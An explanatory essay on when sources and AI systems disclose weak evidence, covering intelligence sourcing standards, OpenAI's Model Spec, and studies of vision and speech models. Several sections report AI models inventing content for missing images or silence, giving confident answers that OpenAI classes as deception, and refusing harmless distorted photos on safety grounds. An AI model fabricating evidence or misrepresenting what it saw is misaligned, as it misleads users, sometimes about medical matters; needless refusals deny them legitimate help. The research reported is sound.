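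The current ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain what causes their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Like the IPCC, analysts rate the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule.

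ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) sets out how intelligence analysts should document their sources. Analysts cite sources in numbered endnotes and should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, which makes circular reporting easier to spot. They add a short "source descriptor" covering whatever affects the source's quality, such as access, motivation, possible bias, or the risk that an enemy is feeding it false information. ODNI strongly encourages them to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, including which matter most and which truly corroborate each other.

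For Curveball, a descriptor might have read: "The source is an engineer seeking asylum who says he worked at the site. A foreign service controls access to him, and US officers have been unable to question him properly." Policymakers would have learned much more from this than from the word "eyewitness". A summary statement would also have had to note that nearly everything depended on him.

These rules still have gaps. Analysts must base the descriptor for a secret source on the documents they receive, so it will not include doubts that nobody wrote down. In a crisis, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with the sourcing within 30 days. Agencies also remove all sourcing information from reports they prepare for the public.

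ODNI has since added ICS 206-01, a standard for public and commercial information. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes it as a response to the rapid growth of such material. According to Pangea Research, the standard covers how to cite a social media post and how to document the use of an AI tool. Readers should therefore be able to tell when an analyst has used an AI system, but the analyst can describe the evidence behind its output only if the system reports it.

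### Do people use the grades as designed?

In the best-known test of the Admiralty code, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) studied 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them one half of a report's grade and asked how likely each possible value of the other half was. Only 10 treated the two halves as independent, as the Army's manual described them. The rest expected the halves to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most probably be rated 3.

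That expectation seems reasonable, because reliable sources should be right more often, but the grades officers gave in practice are more worrying. Samet cites an Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2. Perhaps most of them were of B2 quality, but a grade shared by three-quarters of the reports does little to help a reader choose between them.

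In a follow-up study, student officers' grades differed from their instructors' answers about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information. A flowchart that broke the task into simple questions did not improve their ratings.

Readers also interpreted the labels differently. When Samet asked the captains how probable it was that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. The range for "possibly true" was the same. The captains mostly agreed on the order of the grades, though, so the code seems better at ranking reports than at conveying how probable each one is.

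The captains gave the information grade much more weight than the source grade. On average, they gave a B5 report a 31% chance of being true and an E1 report a 75% chance, so they would have believed the smuggler over the clerk. Samet excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the full group was probably less consistent than these results suggest.

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number for the probability that a report is true, and 21 of the 37 captains also favoured a single scale. A number would remove the confusion over "fairly reliable" but hide whether the doubt comes from the source or from conflicting evidence. An AI system can give a probability and add a sentence explaining the doubt.

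It is harder to tell whether the US directives have improved analysis. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares three tests that agencies have used and finds none of them perfect: whether a report met the writing standards, whether its predictions were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. A report can describe its sources exactly as ICD 206 requires and still be wrong. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study of whether ICD 203 can be used to assess the quality of reasoning, starts with puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them. This makes the reasoning easier to judge against a clear standard, but the puzzles barely test how well analysts handle doubtful sources.

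### Vague descriptions

Critics of journalism and intelligence reports often complain that vague source descriptions protect the writer more than they inform the reader. "A source familiar with the matter" could be a minister or the minister's driver. If the story is false, the writer can blame the source, and readers can't judge whether the writer should have trusted that source.

Some professional advice supports this complaint. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* suggests that journalists consider avoiding the word "anonymous", partly because it can hurt their credibility and partly because it is inaccurate, since the journalist knows who the source is. It also tells reporters to question new sources closely about how they know what they claim. The answers to those questions would give the reader new information, which replacing "anonymous" with another word does not.

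Writers sometimes describe a source vaguely to protect that person. If only three people attended a meeting, "an official who was in the room" may be enough to get someone fired. An AI system that answers from public web pages has no informant to protect, so it can name the page, indicate whether the author witnessed the event, and link to the original report.

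## When should an AI system disclose a weakness in its evidence?

An AI system has to judge when a description of its evidence is worth reading. Someone choosing a film probably doesn't care how many reviews the system found, but a parent measuring out medicine needs to know that the label was smudged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses this choice with a few examples and some general rules.

### OpenAI's rules

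The October 2025 version of the Spec includes two cases in which the model can't read the evidence. In the first, the label on a pill bottle is blurry. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't quite make out the label and ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a reply that the pill looks like ibuprofen. In the second, a user holds a printed page up to the camera and glare hides the text. The model should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. "I can't see what you're showing me" is a violation, presumably because it doesn't tell the user what to change.

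By default, OpenAI also forbids its models to lie, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Because the omission must be deliberate, a model would break this rule by answering "ibuprofen" without mentioning a blur it had detected, but not by failing to detect the blur.

A separate rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", especially if the uncertainty is large or a mistake would have serious consequences. The words "or should" cover users who are likely to ignore a warning they ought to follow.

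The rule on lying is harder to override than the rule on uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions override defaults such as truthfulness, whereas context alone can override a guideline. The rule on uncertainty and the section with the two photo examples are both guidelines. So if an app's users clearly prefer quick answers, the model may leave out some remarks about uncertainty, but not those whose omission would mislead.

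OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty: limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions without a definitive answer, and predictions about the future. The list omits unreliable sources and manipulated input. A doctored screenshot of a bank transfer fits only loosely under limited knowledge, because the model can read the figure clearly.

Some of the Spec's examples partly fill this gap. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should refer to "reports" and add that neither company has confirmed them. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web, and the sample reply credits the website Worldometer and the United Nations data behind its figure. The Spec also suggests expressing doubt with phrases such as "If my sources are correct", but a user wouldn't learn from that phrase that a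 particular site is often wrong.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a pill is ibuprofen, and the outcomes have these invented scores:

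| Reply | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Hedged answer | 8 | −5 | 4.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, the hedged answer is best at 70%. A confident answer is best above about 88%, and giving no answer is best below about 38%.

The reply that OpenAI recommends for the blurry bottle gives no answer, so it would score 0 and rank below a hedged guess. But if the user then reads out the name, the model can give a confident right answer, and the exchange scores 9, which is 10 minus 1 point for the user's trouble. Ranking replies one at a time undervalues disclosure because the benefit often comes in the next reply.

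OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times, so individual rules and examples may have changed. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 revision, which reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

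In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The older pill bottle example has the same weakness, since the label is unreadable and the user can answer a question in a few seconds. A harder case would be a label that shows the drug's name clearly but has a strength that could be 20 or 80 milligrams.

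### What the compliance figures cover

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how its current models behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely six models followed it, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

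| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures don't show how often the models disclose weak evidence. Every conversation is text-only, so none tests how a model handles a blurry label or a page with glare. OpenAI measures behaviour with images in separate internal tests. The set also has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so a score for any single clause would mean little.

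Guo and Wolfe warn against taking their absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight cases by importance or by frequency in real use. The model that did the grading also got the highest score. It may have favoured its own replies, although the researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements of sample replies.

### Reasons to disclose

A speaker who answers without a warning implies that they had good enough evidence to answer. If a pharmacist looks at a bottle and says "ibuprofen", the customer assumes that the pharmacist could read the label. Users probably make the same assumption about an AI system, so failing to disclose weak evidence can leave them with a false belief about that evidence even when the answer is right.

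Someone who uploads an 80-page contract can't see that the software passed only the first 60 pages to the model. If the model replies that the contract has no termination clause, the user will probably believe this is true of the whole contract. The model can prevent this mistake by replying, "I received pages 1 to 60 and found no termination clause." The user then also knows which pages to send again.

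An AI system still has reason to disclose a weakness in its evidence when the user can't fix it, though the case for disclosure is weaker. Suppose someone researching a family tree asks whether an old letter mentions a brother, but half the page is missing and no other copy exists. A plain "no" would be misleading, because the brother's name might have been on the missing half.

### Objections

Warnings take time to read, and people who see too many unimportant ones may start to skip them all. This is a good argument against putting a note on every answer, but it hardly applies to brief notes on serious defects. When a model's actions have many side effects, OpenAI wants it to summarise the key points first and offer the details on request. The same approach would work for weaknesses in evidence.

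A related worry is that a model encouraged to mention weaknesses will hedge everything. Users already complain about this, and OpenAI says its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to feedback. The Spec also treats needless hedging as a fault. In one example, the model correctly recalls a well-known hash (a string of characters computed from a piece of text) but adds "if I remember correctly", which OpenAI marks as a minor issue.

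A specific disclosure can reduce hedging. If a receipt has a crease across the date, "the date is under a crease, but the total is clearly $48.20" lets the user rely on the total, while "this information may be inaccurate" casts doubt on both. Training could still make a model too cautious and cause false abstention, where it declines to answer even though the evidence is good enough.

Disclosures can also shift blame to the user. A developer might add "please verify important information" to every answer and then point to it whenever something goes wrong. Most users can't verify a reading of an X-ray, so the warning protects the developer more than it helps the user. A fairer disclosure would name the defect and suggest something the user can do about it. The model should also do what it can to fix the problem first. OpenAI tells its models to try to fill gaps from context or trusted outside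 sources before they question the user. If an app makes labels illegible by shrinking photos, its developer should fix the app as well as warn people.

Another objection is that users who get used to warnings will take silence as a sign that the evidence is good. Suppose users send 1,000 photos, of which 50 are too blurry to support an answer, and the model never warns about a good photo. These numbers are invented:

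| Blurry photos the model warns about | Photos without a warning | Blurry photos among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 20 of 50 | 980 | 30 (3.1%) |
| 45 of 50 | 955 | 5 (0.5%) |

If the model catches only 20 of the blurry photos, the absence of a warning should reassure users only slightly, but many will probably trust it more than that. Removing the warnings would protect those users, but the 20 people who got a useful warning would lose it. A better solution is for developers to publish how many defects their models miss and tell users which defects the models can't detect at all. For example, a user who knows that a model can't recognise AI-generated images won't take the absence of a warning as evidence that an image is real.

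Finally, some users want only the answer, and some programs can't process anything else. But a request for brevity usually isn't a request to hide problems, and a disclosure can often fit the required format. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a JavaScript program and nothing else. The model has no information about where the program will run, so it states its assumption in a code comment, which programmers can read and the computer will ignore.

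Software that extracts data from invoices could likewise have a field for reporting problems. If a tear runs through the total, the model could leave the amount empty and write "torn" in that field. If the developer provided no such field, an empty amount is still safer than a guess, because the next program would treat a guess like any other number. If someone about to measure out a medicine asks for "just the number" and the number is illegible, the model should say so even though this breaks the requested format, because the user presumably wants the correct dose.

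### A rule for deciding

A simple rule makes OpenAI's rule of thumb more precise. A model should disclose a weakness when

chance that the note changes the user's action × loss avoided if it does > cost of reading the note.

Suppose a parent photographs a bottle of children's medicine and asks for the dose. The model reads 2.5 ml, but a smudge means there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. A wrong dose would do $2,000 worth of harm on average, so checking the bottle avoids an average loss of $200. If a note about the smudge has a 50% chance of making the parent check, the note is worth $100.

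Now suppose the model recommends a comedy after finding only one review. A note disclosing this has a 1% chance of changing the user's choice, and a changed choice spares the user an average of $1 worth of disappointment. In both cases the note takes five seconds to read, which costs about 3 cents if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. All these figures are invented.

| | Dosage label | Film recommendation |
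|---|---|---|
| Chance that the note changes the action | 50% | 1% |
| Average loss avoided if it does | $200 | $1 |
| Value of the note | $100 | 1 cent |
| Cost of reading it | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Disclose? | Yes | No |

Whether an AI system should disclose a weakness in its evidence depends on the stakes rather than the topic. If a teacher asks for a film for a class of seven-year-olds, and the system's only evidence that the film it recommends suits them is an anonymous comment, it should mention that.

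A note can do more harm by making the user less attentive to later warnings than by taking time to read. Suppose the needless note about the comedy lowers the chance that the user heeds a later warning about a dose from 50% to 49.9%. The expected loss is 0.1% of $200, or 20 cents, which is almost seven times the reading cost. Experiments would have to measure how much attention people really lose, as a later section discusses.

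Notes about weak evidence can also do harm by making people doubt a correct answer. A patient who reads that a label was "slightly blurred" might skip a dose that the model had read correctly. An estimate of the loss a note avoids should therefore subtract this harm and the burden of extra checking.

A model can only roughly estimate these quantities. It has no information about whether the parent still has the bottle. But in the example, mistakenly leaving out the dosage note costs $100, while needlessly adding the film note costs a few cents. When the stakes are unclear but could be high, the model should usually disclose the weakness.

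The rule also needs an exception for honesty. Under the rule, a note that half of the family letter is missing has no value, because it wouldn't change what the user does. The AI system should still include the note, because it would change what the user believes about the family, and leaving it out would be lying by omission.

### Forms of disclosure

A disclosure can be a sentence in the answer, a label, a record that the user can open, or a question.

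| Form | Most useful when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the answer | A defect affects a particular claim | Several of them make an answer tedious |
| Label, such as "image quality: low" | People or programs sort many answers | Users must know what each level means |
| Expandable record | Someone may check the answer later | Many users may never open it |
| Question to the user | The user can supply better evidence | The user has to reply |

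OpenAI lets models put a qualifier either beside the relevant claim or at the end of the response. Putting it beside the claim is usually better, because if someone copies one paragraph of a long answer into an email, a qualifier at the end won't go with it.

An expandable record could list the files, page numbers and image sizes that reached the model, along with the searches it ran. The surrounding software should write as much of this record as possible, because it can log a failed upload, whereas a model might describe an image it never received. Citations already provide part of such a record. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, released in November 2026, that search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A citation lets a doctor look up a study but doesn't show how good the study is.

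An AI system should disclose a serious defect in its evidence in the answer itself, not only in a record that users have to open. If a parent asks about the dose on a smudged medicine label, for example, the system should mention the smudge or ask about it. Asking is probably safer, because a parent in a hurry might read "2.5 ml, though the label is smudged" and remember only the number.

OpenAI tells models to weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm a wrong assumption could do. It also suggests that they start on the task while they wait for a reply, where feasible. An AI agent paying 400 invoices overnight, when nobody is awake to answer questions, can pay the legible ones, hold back the three with smudged account numbers, and ask about those in the morning.

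## Do models say when an image or recording is degraded or missing?

OpenAI wants its models to mention a blurred label and ask for a better look. Researchers test how models behave by damaging photos and recordings step by step, or removing them, and comparing the answers. Many of these experiments record only whether an answer is right and the model's stated confidence, but others also check whether the answer mentions the problem.

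### Confidence on degraded photos

Claude 3 Opus correctly identified the bridge in a clear photo as the Togetsukyo Bridge in Arashiyama, Kyoto. When researchers blurred the photo, the model answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and when they blurred it further, it answered "Lake Como in Italy". Its stated confidence never fell below 60%. The less specific answer was reasonable given the blur, but the Italian one was wrong, and a user could hardly have told the difference from the confidence figures.

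The bridge example is one of more than 3,700 answers that Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro collected for *Know What You do not Know* (2025). They tested Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Vision and Gemini Pro Vision on 78 questions about photos, adding noise, blur or JPEG compression at five strengths. On the 36 everyday questions, accuracy slipped as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable and above accuracy. On 29 deliberately tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. For example, GPT-4 Vision identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% stated confidence. After the researchers added noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

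The models sometimes declined to answer when the damage was severe, which is often the right response. GPT-4 Vision declined blurry photos much more often than the others and was also the best calibrated, though part of its lead in calibration may come from the scoring, since the accuracy figures exclude refusals. Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds although none of the photos was explicit, probably because it mistook the distortion for explicit content. A user who gets that refusal would look for something offensive in the photo instead of taking a sharper one.

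The three models in the study above are now obsolete, and its photos were damaged artificially. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, used 1,859 real photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. GPT-4.1, the best of the four models they tested, identified 98% of the products in clear photos, but 75% when the photo was blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed, and 69% when it had several such flaws. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. Newer models have since replaced the GPT and Gemini versions.

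These accuracy figures show who would benefit from captions that mention flaws, though not how often the captions did so. Blind users often can't tell what is wrong with a photo, such as that a soup can is half out of the frame. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 people, many of whom found taking a good photo the hardest part of the process. The error they reported most often was a caption that left out critical information, such as the brand or the ingredients. The researchers also cite an experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes. If a caption included "The left side of the label is outside the photo", a blind user would know that the caption may be incomplete and which way to move the camera.

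### What models reveal about their own errors

A model could have useful information about its errors without putting it into words. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, looked for this in two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. For each of 100 photos of food, the models had to choose the food's name from four options. Ferdous damaged the photos in six ways that imitate flaws in phone photos, such as motion blur, glare and poor light.

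Most types of image damage had little effect. The exception was severe underexposure, which Ferdous simulated by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%.

Ferdous also recorded the probability that Qwen2-VL assigned to each word fragment of its answer, and averaged these to get an internal confidence score. The comparison uses AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

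| Photos | Correct answers | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate underexposure | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe underexposure | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The internal figure separated right from wrong answers far better, except in severe underexposure, where it was needed most. But some of these numbers are based on very few mistakes. The 0.92 in the top row is based on a single wrong answer, because accuracy was 99% on 100 undamaged photos. The rows for glare and blur are somewhat better evidence, with about 13 and 7 mistakes.

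SmolVLM showed the same pattern more weakly, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% when photos were severely underexposed. It rarely stated a confidence, whatever the prompt. The test required the models to pick an option, so neither could respond that the photo was too dark. Ferdous recommends checking the brightness of photos before they reach such a model, since neither kind of confidence is a reliable warning.

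A much larger study of newer models supports part of this result. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers tracked their loss of accuracy at lower resolutions and showed which kinds of visual task each model was unusually bad at. The confidence they stated in words showed little of this. Developers can often read these probabilities, but people using a chat app normally can't.

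Kim and Moon also showed each model three sample questions with images at one level of degradation and asked it to predict what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. Under blur, 24 of the 25 open models in this test predicted a drop in accuracy, and 23 predicted too large a drop. Many predicted that their accuracy would fall to zero, but it fell only to the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions.

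A model that predicts zero correct answers from a badly blurred page may therefore be right that the page is unreadable and wrong only about how often a guess succeeds. The experiment suggests that models can recognise blur as a problem, at least when someone asks about it. But a model that issued a warning whenever it made such a pessimistic prediction would often warn about photos it could read.

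When the images contained more objects to count, every open model instead underestimated how much its accuracy would fall, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for 1 to 3. Kim and Moon found that, for nearly every model, the average drop among the other open models was a better forecast than the model's own prediction. For damaged images, the errors in GPT-6.1 Terra's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions were only 2 and 3 percentage points larger than the errors from using that average, compared with 15 points larger for the open models on average. A developer could therefore base warnings on measured error rates instead of asking the model for a forecast.

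### How expectation replaces a blurred image

Models usually still answer questions about a blurred photo, because they also have a prior about what it is likely to show. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested what models answer when the image and the prior disagree. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and a model that answers "parrot" is following its prior instead of the image. A picture counted only if the model gave the expected answer (here, "parrot") when it received no image, so "eagle" had to come from the picture. Even with clean pictures, the eleven open models gave the expected answer in 18% to 36% of cases, depending on the model.

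They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula to the results:

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Image clarity, τ, is 1 for a clean image and 1/(1 + σ²) for an image with a blur of width σ. The strength of the prior, π, is measured by how strongly the model favors the expected answer when it is given no image, compared with how strongly it does so on the average question. The weight of clarity is a and the weight of the prior is b. The values of a, b and c differ between models.

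For LLaVA-1.5, one of the open models, a is 0.31. A blur of width 3 gives a clarity of 1/10, so the formula changes by 0.31 × log(1/10), or about −0.71. Adding −0.71 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 0.49. The same blur therefore roughly halves the odds that the image wins, whether the prior is weak or strong. The starting percentages here are invented:

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
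|---|---|---|
| Clean image wins | 75% | 50% |
| Odds for the clean image | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after the blur | 1.47 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |
| Blurred image wins | 60% | 33% |

The heaviest blur had a larger effect. When Vankadaru and DuTell applied it to images at the size the model receives, the share of questions on which the model's answer followed the image rather than its prior fell by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. They found no sign that the effect of blur depends on the strength of the prior, which is why the terms for blur and prior strength are added.

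It is reasonable for a model to give a blurred image less weight, because under Bayes' rule unclear evidence should move the odds less. But the answer doesn't show that the model has done this. "A parrot" is as fluent as "an eagle", so the user can't tell whether it describes the picture or pirates in general. In a medical scan or a photo of a road, the unusual detail is often the reason for asking.

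The formula describes a tendency but predicts individual answers poorly. Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance in whether the model followed the image or its prior, and the formula's AUROC for individual decisions was 0.60 to 0.71. A rule that warned users whenever a photo was blurred beyond some limit would therefore miss many images the model overrode and flag many it had read correctly.

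The location of the damage matters. When Vankadaru and DuTell removed the colour from the object that contradicted the expected answer, such as the eagle, most models shifted towards the expected answer. Removing the colour from an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect. When a picture was blurred, models followed the image more often if only the contradicting object was restored. This favours a disclosure such as "I can't make out the bird clearly" over a general remark about image quality, because blur elsewhere in the picture may do no harm.

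Resizing an image before the model processes it can also remove the damage. Three of the models receive pictures only 224 or 336 pixels wide. When the researchers blurred the full-size originals, shrinking removed most of the blur, and the weight of clarity was near zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01). When they blurred the resized copies instead, it rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. A photo that looks blurry on a user's phone may therefore be as clear as any other once it is resized. An app that checks photos for blur should check the resized copy, or it will ask for new photos that make no difference.

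Information about the eagle usually reached the place where the model forms its answer after 53% to 74% of the layers. Disabling 20 components that carry it there made models stop following the image in 2% to 25% of the cases where they had followed it. Strengthening those components made models follow the image in only 12% to 33% of the cases where they had followed the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell also cite studies in which researchers could still read the image's content from a model's activations when the model had followed the prior. So a model that answers "parrot" has often detected the eagle but not used that information.

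Sharpening the object didn't help either, and cropping the picture to the object lowered the image's success rate on most models. In a smaller version of the experiment, clarity also mattered for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the effect isn't confined to small open models.

### Images that never arrived

A model that receives no image can rely only on its prior. *MIRAGE* measured how often models describe an image anyway. The researchers wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views, and sent them with no picture and no other instructions. GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

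The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. This probably underestimates how often they invented images, since the count would have excluded hesitant descriptions of imaginary scans. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro read the number BYR 3342 from an imaginary Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in an imaginary crowd.

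Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence made this worse. Developers often include this instruction because it improves accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, most models given the instruction produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, apparently because they treated the instruction as evidence that an image was present.

Mirages were rarer in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer APIs, which suggests that the apps have some protection. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that protection. This is worrying for software that counts an attachment as soon as the user selects it, because if the upload then fails, the model would be told there is an attachment but receive no file.

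Most of the medical mirages were diagnoses of disease. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide. Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases much more often than it answered "normal" or refused to diagnose, combined. Frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore be sent to hospital because of an invented diagnosis. False reassurance is also possible, as when GPT-5 reported clear lungs from an X-ray that wasn't there.

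#### Test scores without images

The same researchers ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. For example, on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% of questions right with the images and about 44% (456 of 1,042) without them.

The ratio overstates how much of their performance the models kept without images, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 24 points without the images and 41.5 with them, so GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of microscope images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, and it beat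 radiologists by more than 10% on average on unseen questions from the same collection.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it answered as if it had the image. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the question, whereas one that answers as if it had the image also exploits hidden patterns in the test. They infer this from the scores and haven't identified the mechanism.

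This finding means that developers who test disclosure will miss many guessable questions if they look for them by asking a model to guess. It also shows that telling a model plainly that evidence is missing changes how it answers. If the software around the model detects a failed upload, it should probably add a sentence about the failure to the prompt instead of relying on the model to detect the gap.

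*MIRAGE* tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families, all of which now have successors. Other researchers have found similar rates. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on 19,004 examples. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ten models had initial rates of 45% to 88% when the image was blank or belonged to another question. Training then reduced these rates sharply, as a later section describes.

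### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI ran its own version of this experiment by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counting how often a model answered anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that the older o3 answered 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking answered 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

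The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, split the test according to how strictly the prompt fixed the format of the answer:

| Model | GPT-5 report | GPT-5.2 report, lenient format | GPT-5.2 report, strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | 54% | 88.8% |

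OpenAI attributes the rise partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer". A model that strictly follows this instruction can't mention that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction. This explanation fits the large gap between GPT-5.2's two scores, but it can't account for the whole rise, because the rate also rose from 34% to 54% when the format was lenient. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with the later figures, since OpenAI could have changed the prompts between the reports.

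OpenAI classifies these results as "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. That label may be too harsh for some of them, since a model might supply an integer without detecting that the chart is missing. The user needs the same warning either way, but the developer needs to know whether the model detected the problem, because rewarding honest reports can't help much if it didn't.

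The average across all conversations hides the problem. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's deception rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, while the missing-chart rate rose. When a web browsing tool returned errors, the two models gave deceptive answers at similar rates (9.4% and 9.1%). Evidently, a model that learns to admit when one kind of evidence is missing doesn't necessarily do so for another kind.

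OpenAI has since released several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that this model asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, and lists poorer questioning when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images, not whether it notices a missing image. The rate changed greatly between earlier releases, in both directions, so a current model may not behave like GPT-5 or GPT-5.2.

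### Speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems make a similar mistake with silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper, the best-studied of these systems, on 1,810 clips that contained no speech, so the correct transcript was always empty. The table compares Whisper large-v3 with a version that the Malaysian company Mesolitica retrained partly on recordings without speech.

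| | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words for music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words for other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that someone did speak | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The text Whisper invents is often a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model, so when the audio provides little information, it relies on its learned expectations about which words are likely and writes something fluent.

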